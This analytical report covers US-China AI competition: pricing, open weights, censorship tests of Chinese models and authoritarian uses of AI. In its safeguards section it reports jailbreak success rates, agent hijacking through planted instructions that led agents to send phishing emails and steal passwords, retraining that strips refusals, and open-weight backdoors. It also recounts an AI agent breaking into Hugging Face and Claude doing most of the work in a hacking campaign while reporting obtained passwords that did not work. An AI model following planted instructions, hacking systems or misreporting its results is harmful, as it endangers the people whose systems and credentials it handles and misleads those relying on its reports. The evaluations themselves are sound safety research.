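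The US government found a real case of this in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. That result is more than a year old, and newer Chinese models have a much larger price advantage. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking test using 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to figures cited in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). At those prices, the money spent on Opus would buy nearly twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2 and about 71 times as many from V4 Pro. DeepSeek's advantage may have since shrunk, because it significantly raised the prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August, according to Global Times.

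Opus cost only $0.85 per million tokens in that test, far below its list price, probably because of caching. A model working on a long task rereads the same files many times, and developers charge much less for text the system has already processed. In China, Alibaba charges 12 yuan per million new input tokens and 1.5 yuan per million cached ones. If 90 percent of input tokens are cached, the average price is 2.55 yuan per million, about a fifth of the list price. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, a newsletter article based on conversations with people in the industry, says cached tokens make up most of what customers pay for in a coding session. A fair comparison therefore needs each model's cache price, token use and success rate, but published price lists give only the cache price.

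### Revenue

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, which doesn't show its calculation. The total depends on what counts as AI revenue, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also use their models to improve their shops, games and advertising, and that income is hard to separate. But figures for single companies are consistent with a large gap. Moonshot reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8*. Anthropic gave up a similar sum in 2025 when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies.

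Part of the reason is that DeepSeek gives its weights away. More than 40 companies offer V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, DonanımHaber reports, and DeepSeek earns nothing directly when a customer chooses another host. Competition among them, together with caching, has brought the average price down to about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. If 2 percent of the model's 100 trillion weekly tokens were output, all its hosts together would have taken

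98 million × $0.0094 + 2 million × $0.65 ≈ $2.2 million

Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion tokens that week, about a fifteenth as many. The older Opus models cost $0.85 per million tokens in the hacking test, and the list price has since fallen by a fifth, which suggests a price of about $0.68 for Opus 5.5 and revenue of about $4.5 million for the week. This estimate is rough, because ordinary customers may cache more or less than UK AISI did. If 5 percent of DeepSeek's tokens were output, the two revenue figures would be nearly equal. Either way, DeepSeek's much higher token volume did not bring it more revenue.

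A company can also lose market share while its business grows. OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in a week in November 2025. A year later, the three American models in the top nine alone processed more than two and a half times that amount. Many of the new tokens came from work that customers would not have paid American prices for, such as having an agent search a large codebase overnight. Chinese models can win nearly all of this traffic without reducing Anthropic's revenue. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates that cheaper tokens cut OpenRouter's income per token by about 60 percent even as its total revenue grew.

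The leading labs keep the customers who would lose more from a model's mistake than they spend on tokens. A company that pays a programmer $100 an hour will gladly spend a few dollars more on a model that saves ten minutes. But the labs spend enormous sums on chips and training, so their revenue is a poor guide to their profit.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warned that cheap Chinese models could turn America's best models into expensive niche products. This could happen if cheap models become good enough for most of the work customers now give to expensive ones. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that open weights have already destroyed the big labs' advantage. He relies heavily on comparing R1's reported training cost of under $6 million, which covers only the final runs, with Amodei's projection of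 $5 billion to $10 billion for a frontier model. The revenue figures are also evidence against his conclusion.

Chinese competition has probably limited what American labs can charge. Anthropic's input price fell from $5 for Opus 5 to $4 for Opus 5.5, and The Dong-A Ilbo describes a wave of cheaper American models as a response to Chinese ones. Better methods also lower costs every year, so competition may not explain the whole drop in prices.

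### American open models

OpenAI responded in 2025 with gpt-oss, two open-weight models under a permissive licence. The larger runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. By May 2026 developers had downloaded it 37.8 million times, six times as often as the next most popular model of similar size in Lambert and Brand's data. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter in late November. Nvidia has good reason to give models away, because running them requires chips, which it sells.

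The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to computing power. Chan agrees with the plan that the shortage of strong American open models leaves China an important route to foreign users, and he suggests that the government pay American labs to release some. Without such help, OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to publish their best models, since anyone could then sell access to them. Small open models do not threaten their main business in the same way.

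### Chinese labs and closed models

Some Chinese labs have tried to earn more by keeping their best models closed. In spring 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its own services, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI giants pivot toward proprietary models to drive revenue, performance* (2026) said the companies wanted to capture the full value of their models' use. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed, although smaller Qwen models stayed open.

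ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the shift to a lack of money. Gulf state investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source in its policy documents but did not pay for it. ChinaTalk expected Chinese companies to keep releasing smaller open models to win foreign users, while the most expensive models would have to earn back their costs.

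Alibaba, the largest company, soon reversed course. On 19 July, three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it said it would publish the weights of its next generation of models. It did so in August, according to Yicai's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), and The Decoder noted that Qwen3.8-Max was the first of Alibaba's "Max" flagships with public weights. Competition with Moonshot was one likely reason. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* suggests another, a speech that month in which President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness". That phrase could also cover software tools and data, so it does not commit any lab to publishing its best model.

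Chinese labs still face financial pressure to close their models. Moonshot's technicians told The Strategist in May that their research team preferred open models and their marketing team wanted the revenue from closed ones. Reuters has also reported that Chinese officials met with labs to discuss limiting foreign access to the labs' most advanced models. The labs seem more likely to release a mix of open and closed models than to commit fully to either.

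### Who gains power from open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that open models take power away from a few companies, and an incident in July 2026 gives them a strong example. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff set out to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. Staff finished the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI later identified one of its own unreleased models as the main cause of the break-in.

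Open weights give the most control to the owners of large data centres. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital can download the model but will have to pay someone else to run it, though it can choose the host.

Critics reply that open weights replace reliance on American companies with reliance on Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* accepts that a company can keep any model it has downloaded, but argues that the company will fall behind if it can't get the next version. American developers of open models also rely on Chinese ones. The start-up Thinking Machines, for example, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training its own model, Inkling. Open weights can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Sequoia, an investment firm, wants American labs to sell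 vetted companies the right to train on their models' answers. That would reduce the dependence, but it would also give AI start-ups a cheap way to improve their models.

Both arguments can be right because they cover different periods. Downloaded models protect users today from a sudden loss of service, but relying on Chinese upgrades for years would still leave them exposed. Strong American open models would reduce that exposure while still letting users choose their hosts.

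### When withholding a model delays misuse

Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, but keeping a model closed helps only if would-be attackers cannot get something equally useful elsewhere. Commey's welfare model sets out the conditions. It gives each group a rate λ at which its members find an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. At time t after a decision to publish or withhold, publication has added this much to a group's expected capability:

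q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Suppose skilled attackers need six months on average to find a substitute, so λ is 2. Three months after the decision, publication gives them 61 percent of the model's full usefulness over what they would have had anyway. After a year it gives them only 14 percent, because most of them would have found a substitute by then. If the people who defend software need two years on average, publication still gives them 61 percent after a year. In that case, withholding the model mostly delays the defenders.

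Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not steal or copy one. He assumes they have almost no substitutes for the model, so publication gives them nearly its full benefit for as long as it matters. These attackers are the strongest reason in his model for keeping weights private. Removable safeguards can still be worth having because such attackers may not bother to remove them.

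For a simplified version of the model, Commey derives a threshold. Let θ be the net cost of publishing if skilled attackers had no other source, as a share of all the harm they could do with the model. Publishing is better when their rate exceeds

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. With Commey's illustrative ρ of 0.35 and a θ of 0.8, λ* is 1.4, which means an average wait of about 8.6 months. If skilled attackers would find a substitute sooner than that, withholding does more harm than good. If θ is 1 or more, because casual misuse would be very damaging or the harm permanent, no threshold exists and the lab should keep the model closed however fast attackers find substitutes.

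A lab can also give the model to selected defenders before publishing it, but this works only if they repair their systems before attackers find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to make repairs and attackers take three months to find a substitute, so a one-year head start succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after it began selling access, which left little time for repairs.

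Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages count combinations of assumptions and are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for closed models rose to 32.3 percent, almost level with the 33.4 percent for publishing with safeguards. The analysis is more useful for showing what a lab would have to measure than for choosing a policy.

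The market data cast doubt on its assumption that casual attackers have no substitute for a closed American model. If a comparable Chinese model is free to download and costs pennies to run, keeping the American model closed mostly leads them to use the Chinese one. Withholding the American model delays them only when it is clearly better than anything public. Open models recently trailed closed ones by about four to eight months on most measures, so the delay may last only that long. It could be shorter for attackers who don't need the best model, and longer if Chinese labs stop releasing their best models openly.

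Labs' commercial interests do not match these conditions. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the revenue even if withholding the weights delays nobody, so it may restrict more than the public interest requires. A company that publishes weights to win users has an incentive to restrict too little, because it gains popularity while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

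## Tests of Chinese models for censorship and safeguards

Developers around the world now build on Chinese models, so it matters outside China whether those models reflect the Chinese state's politics. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment before release, and officials check how models answer politically sensitive questions.

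### How a censorship test works

Researchers ask Chinese and foreign models the same questions, often in several languages, and repeat each question because a model's answers vary. People or software sort the answers into refusals, evasions, false statements and accurate replies. A good test also needs harmless control questions, because a weak or generally cautious model would do badly on many subjects, not only politically sensitive ones.

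In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time, and the other Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

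The rate of false answers varied more from model to model. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models, but two other Chinese models were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that general weakness does not explain it. Censored training data could also cause the gap, since Chinese websites carry little about protests. But each model refused at fairly similar rates in English and Chinese, and these differences were much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The study is dated, though, because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and only two of the nine models,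 DeepSeek and GPT-4o, came from their 2025 round of tests.

### The same request in different countries

A newer experiment avoids much of the difficulty of comparing different models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the word for the government. The four Chinese models included Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the four American ones included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In English they refused at these rates:

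| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Changing a request's setting from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by 62 percentage points in the Chinese models and 23 in the American ones. The 39-point difference is a better estimate of what is distinctive about the Chinese models than the 62-point increase. The American models may also have refused more often because they learned from the same censored sources, or because political organising in China can endanger the user.

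The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people, by 27 percentage points on average. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24 percent of requests that only expressed support. This resembles China's social media censorship, which earlier research found was harsher on collective action than on criticism. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Most of the models could distinguish the two kinds of request when asked to classify them, so misclassification doesn't explain the extra refusals.

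Liu and colleagues also compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. Chinese models showed no statistically significant extra tendency to refuse the political ones. There is therefore strong evidence that these models treat China as a special case, but only weak evidence that they are unusually cautious about politics in general.

The Chinese models deflected political requests in 23 percent of their answers in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counts only explicit refusals would miss these deflections.

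In September 2025, CAISI used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics to compare how often three DeepSeek models and four American ones repeated the Communist Party's claims, according to the technology site iHLS. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones.

Later that year, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. On the same set, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was about as censored in Chinese as Kimi. Kimi's scores suggest that Chinese speakers abroad who use the model in Chinese would see far more of the official line than a Spanish company using it in Spanish.

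### Hosted filters and trained weights

A company can censor a model by putting a filter on its own website or app, which blocks questions or replaces answers. It can also train the model to refuse or to give the government's position, and that behaviour remains when someone downloads the weights.

Tests of DeepSeek's service found some filtering. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), the service answered 12 of the researchers' questions with a stock suggestion to change the subject. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. Much more often, the model's final answer differed from its visible reasoning, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language.

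Researchers separate censorship in a model's weights from censorship by the company's filter by running the downloaded weights on their own servers, without the filter. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the party narratives it found came from the weights. The American security firm CrowdStrike did the same with R1. According to its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites research by Naseh and colleagues that found R1's censorship in several languages and in models distilled from R1.

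Researchers can also look inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that strengthening a single internal feature, a pattern of activity linked to one idea, made a model produce Beijing's position on Hong Kong, which a hosted filter could not cause.

Evidence is mixed on whether retraining removes the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the answer from a model distilled from it was that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. CrowdStrike found that a Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 often had stronger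 biases than R1.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the training examples. A developer who copies all of R1's answers will probably copy its refusals too, but one who removes the political answers or adds accurate ones may not. A model corrected on one question about Uyghurs may still be wrong about Taiwan or Tibet, so anyone who retrains a Chinese model has to test it on each subject.

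### American models as the baseline

American models also absorb Chinese state material. Fortune (2026) reported on a Nature paper that studied Chinese propaganda in a public training dataset, and noted that there was no evidence Beijing had deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, using a classifier that was 91 percent accurate. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) says American models often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping while readily criticising democratic leaders, but it is an AI-generated summary and weaker evidence than the studies.

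American models' answers also vary with language. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), since updated with newer models, scored answers about China's claims in the South China Sea, with negative scores favouring China. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.27 in English and 0.05 in Chinese, and Qwen3.6-Plus went from −0.38 to −2.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely changed, at −1.73 and −1.91. If American models lean towards Beijing in Chinese, comparing a Chinese model with them understates how far it departs from an accurate answer.

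### Political prompts and insecure code

CrowdStrike claims that R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions something the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. It gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail about the customer, such as its business or location. Without such details, 19 percent of R1's programs had vulnerabilities, close to the 16 percent that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but going from 19 to 27.2 is an increase of about 43 percent.

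The test covered 121 combinations of details, each with 50 requests repeated five times, for 250 answers per combination. If the baseline also rested on 250 independent answers, the 8.2-point rise is about 2.2 times its standard error, which would usually count as statistically significant. But about six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would reach that threshold by chance. The claim is more believable because CrowdStrike found similar effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all of which are subject to Chinese censorship.

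Another AI model judged the code, and a human check of 85 answers found that it identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time. Its errors would distort the result only if they were more common for some prompts than for others. A larger weakness is that CrowdStrike's post gives no figures for how the same political details affected Western models' code. CrowdStrike also sells protection against security threats, so it benefits from attention to its findings.

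CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that political training may have led R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of CrowdStrike's finding. The closest later study, *SecDrift* (2026), tested how industry wording affects code security, but warned that its rewritten prompts had also changed the programming tasks. CrowdStrike avoided that problem by keeping the tasks the same. Its finding is a good reason to test code from R1 carefully, but it is too little evidence for a general claim about Chinese models.

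### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguard tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack. Testers often repeat the requests with a "jailbreak", wording meant to get past the model's refusals. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

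CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow such instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

Newer Chinese models do not all share these weaknesses. In July 2026, CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to the model eventually did better. GLM-5.2 withstood more tailored attacks than other open models did, but fewer than the closed American models. It also refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than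 the American models did.

SaferAI, a non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. The model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both evaluations found that GLM-5.2 helps with practical hacking work, but CAISI also asked questions with an obviously criminal purpose, and the model did much better on those.

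CAISI tested the American models with their developers' hosted safeguards switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 as bare weights on its own servers. This setup reflects what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it, but it exaggerates the difference in how the companies trained their models. Z.ai's own service might also refuse more requests.

According to Anthropic, an April 2026 assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models. Anthropic calls the assessment independent, but *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-drafted newsletter summary, notes that some of the researchers came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The summary adds that one tester retrained the model and cut its refusals from 100 to 5 percent while preserving its main abilities. This risk applies to open-weight models from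 any country, because users can retrain American ones too.

### What Chinese labs publish about safety

Anthropic reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these labs, and its count may be out of date, but Z.ai more recently published no safeguard or agent-security results for GLM-5.2.

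Labs may test more than they publish. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer model.

Western governments were slow to publish tests of Chinese models. A former US State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. He added that, until 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had published evaluations only of American systems.

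### State priorities or thin resources

Chinese developers know how to train a model to refuse, since their models decline most requests for help with political organising in China. The government checks political answers before release, so a lab with little money and staff has a strong reason to work on those first. If labs do this, authoritarian rule contributes to weak safeguards by drawing effort away from them, even though Beijing has no obvious interest in helping foreign criminals.

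Resources and company choices probably matter too. DeepSeek has far fewer staff than Anthropic. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks much better than earlier Chinese models, even though the start-up that made it operates under the same government.

Open release alone does not explain DeepSeek's 94 percent compliance rate either, because one of CAISI's four American reference models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If the American models' 8 percent rate is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. But OpenAI has far more money for safety work than DeepSeek. A fairer comparison would use open models from American or European developers of DeepSeek's size, but none of these evaluations did.

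## Studies of how authoritarian governments use AI

People who fear an authoritarian lead worry less about what a chatbot refuses to discuss than about what a state could do with AI. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen its army, and that better models would help it do more of each. The most careful research on repression covers facial recognition, where Chinese companies excelled before DeepSeek existed.

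### Protests and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to control unrest, and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts for the names of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

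When unrest in a prefecture (an area around a city) rose by one standard deviation, police AI contracts there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. In the paper's data, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases hardly rose before the unrest, and the effect faded after a quarter. The same agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

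The timing alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. An algorithm searched combinations of 18 weather measures for those that best predicted unrest. Weather predicted little by itself, so they combined it with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, since a thunderstorm matters more when people are ready to protest.

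When the analysis used only the unrest that these combinations of weather conditions predicted, the estimated effect rose from 0.2 to almost 0.4. The larger figure is fragile because it comes from a single random division of the data. Across 100 such divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, which still supports a causal effect, but one closer to the simpler estimate of 0.2. The method assumes that the weather affects police purchases only through unrest. Allowing for local income and government revenue made little difference to the results, which makes this assumption more plausible.

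To find out whether the technology suppressed protest, Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures with different stocks of police AI reacted to weather that favours unrest. Their main estimate is

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S

where S is how far the prefecture's stock of police AI lies above the average, in standard deviations. In an average prefecture, a one-unit rise in protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, it raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Large stocks of both AI and cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no significant effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a modern, well-run local government.

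This is weaker evidence than the finding about purchases. In its simplest form, the estimate is borderline statistically significant, though it passes the usual threshold when the researchers add all their controls. Unlike the weather, a prefecture's stock of AI is not close to random, and police who buy a lot of it may also recruit more informers or make more arrests. Controlling for police hiring hardly changed the estimate, but the researchers had no measure of everything else the police did.

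The purchases also helped the sellers. In the two years after its first security contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm registered about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of these were for commercial customers. Firms whose first contract came from a non-security agency in a similar area gained much less. Security contracts probably helped more because they gave firms data, such as police surveillance video, that they could also use to train products for shops. Firms with security contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, although few firms exported at all.

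The researchers conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, contrary to an old belief that dictatorships stifle innovation. They do not claim that AI is the main reason China is politically stable, or that repression is the main source of its AI. Only 14 percent of the facial-recognition firms had a security contract.

### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether China spreads repression by selling these systems. It uses data on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

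The totals are close, so the claim that China specialises in surveillance depends on a comparison with other exports. After adjusting for the size of the economies and the distance between them, most exporters were about 36 percentage points less likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than another advanced product, while China was about 12 points more likely. The comparison is rough because the data on other products come from customs records, whose categories are broad enough to include steam turbines.

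Buyers differed more clearly:

| Average number of surveillance-AI deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI overall, and Chinese firms sold to them too. But relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias. Because American firms may not disclose embarrassing deals, the researchers repeated the comparison of China with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, and got similar results.

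Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when their unrest was one standard deviation higher. They did not buy more American systems in those years, and mature democracies did not buy more Chinese systems when their own unrest was higher.

Showing that the imports then damaged democracy is much harder. Elections became less fair in countries that bought more Chinese systems during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues say the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. The association was about as large for American systems, though less certain. Beraja and colleagues also report that only one of 21 countries with high imports during unrest became a full democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. If imports made no difference, chance would produce a split at least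 that favourable to their argument about one time in nine.

In mature democracies, buying Chinese surveillance AI during unrest was not associated with weaker elections. The buyer's institutions therefore seem to matter more than the software's origin. An American lead in AI would do little for people whose governments can buy what they need from either the United States or China.

### From facial recognition to language models

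The finding that repression stimulates innovation probably does not apply well to frontier models. Facial-recognition companies need labelled images of faces, which the police have in large numbers. Frontier labs need computing power, as well as text and code, which are mostly available from other sources. Police contracts can bring in revenue, but they don't provide the Nvidia chips that Chinese labs lack.

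The finding that AI helps to suppress unrest may carry over better to language models. Facial recognition lets police identify people who attended a protest. With a language model, they can also summarise what people wrote beforehand and pick out possible organisers, which used to require many literate, trusted employees.

Evidence that authoritarian governments have begun to use AI comes from leaks, company investigations and procurement records. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag posts on sensitive subjects, including Taiwan, rural poverty and corrupt police officers. Nobody identified the system's owner. In *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, described the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. It also found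 that large Chinese technology companies sell automated censorship tools to smaller ones.

OpenAI found similar projects among its users. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. That October it described a user who wanted help with a proposal for tracking the movements of Uyghurs. OpenAI could see the requests, but not whether anyone built the systems or they worked. *AI-tocracy* compared hundreds of places over several years and measured how unrest changed, but there is no comparable study of language models yet.

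### Army tenders and cyber operations

Research on the Chinese army's use of AI relies heavily on procurement notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters reported no state ownership. The army therefore buys from many ordinary technology companies, and this makes it harder for the United States to restrict military buyers without also restricting civilian ones.

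In October 2025, Reuters reviewed papers, patents and tenders and found a dozen army tenders from that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen. It also described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that was said to run on DeepSeek's technology. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built.

A tender shows that a military unit wanted something and had a budget for it, and an award shows that a supplier promised to deliver it. Neither shows that the system arrived, worked outside a demonstration, or became part of how soldiers fight. Tenders can also understate what an army has, because it does not publish its most secret purchases. Anthropic goes beyond the public documents when it describes DeepSeek models as "deployed" to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also expects new capabilities to reach the field in "weeks,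 not years". That is plausible for software that analyses documents, but much less so for weapons, which need new hardware, testing and training.

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, so the army can use them without the company's cooperation. A tender that names DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that the company itself works for the military.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to hack into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures or its attribution of the attack to the Chinese state.

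The attackers used an American model, so they needed only an account and a way to disguise what they were using it for, not a Chinese lead in AI. The lead matters more for how long defenders have to prepare. After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to exploit those flaws. This is one of the better arguments for a lead of even a few months, but it assumes that Beijing would get early access to the model and keep the flaws secret.

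### Why rulers need people to enforce their orders

The strongest claim about authoritarian AI is that it could replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders. A dictator cannot personally read every message or arrest every opponent, so he needs police, soldiers and officials, who cost money, make mistakes and sometimes disobey. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, the coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI enforced a ruler's orders, as in Aschenbrenner's picture of robot soldiers, he would no longer need to keep human enforcers loyal. Anthropic expects this to allow repression on a far greater scale.

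*AI-tocracy* partly supports the argument's forecast, because Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition. But a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, presumably to use the system's output, and officers still made the arrests.

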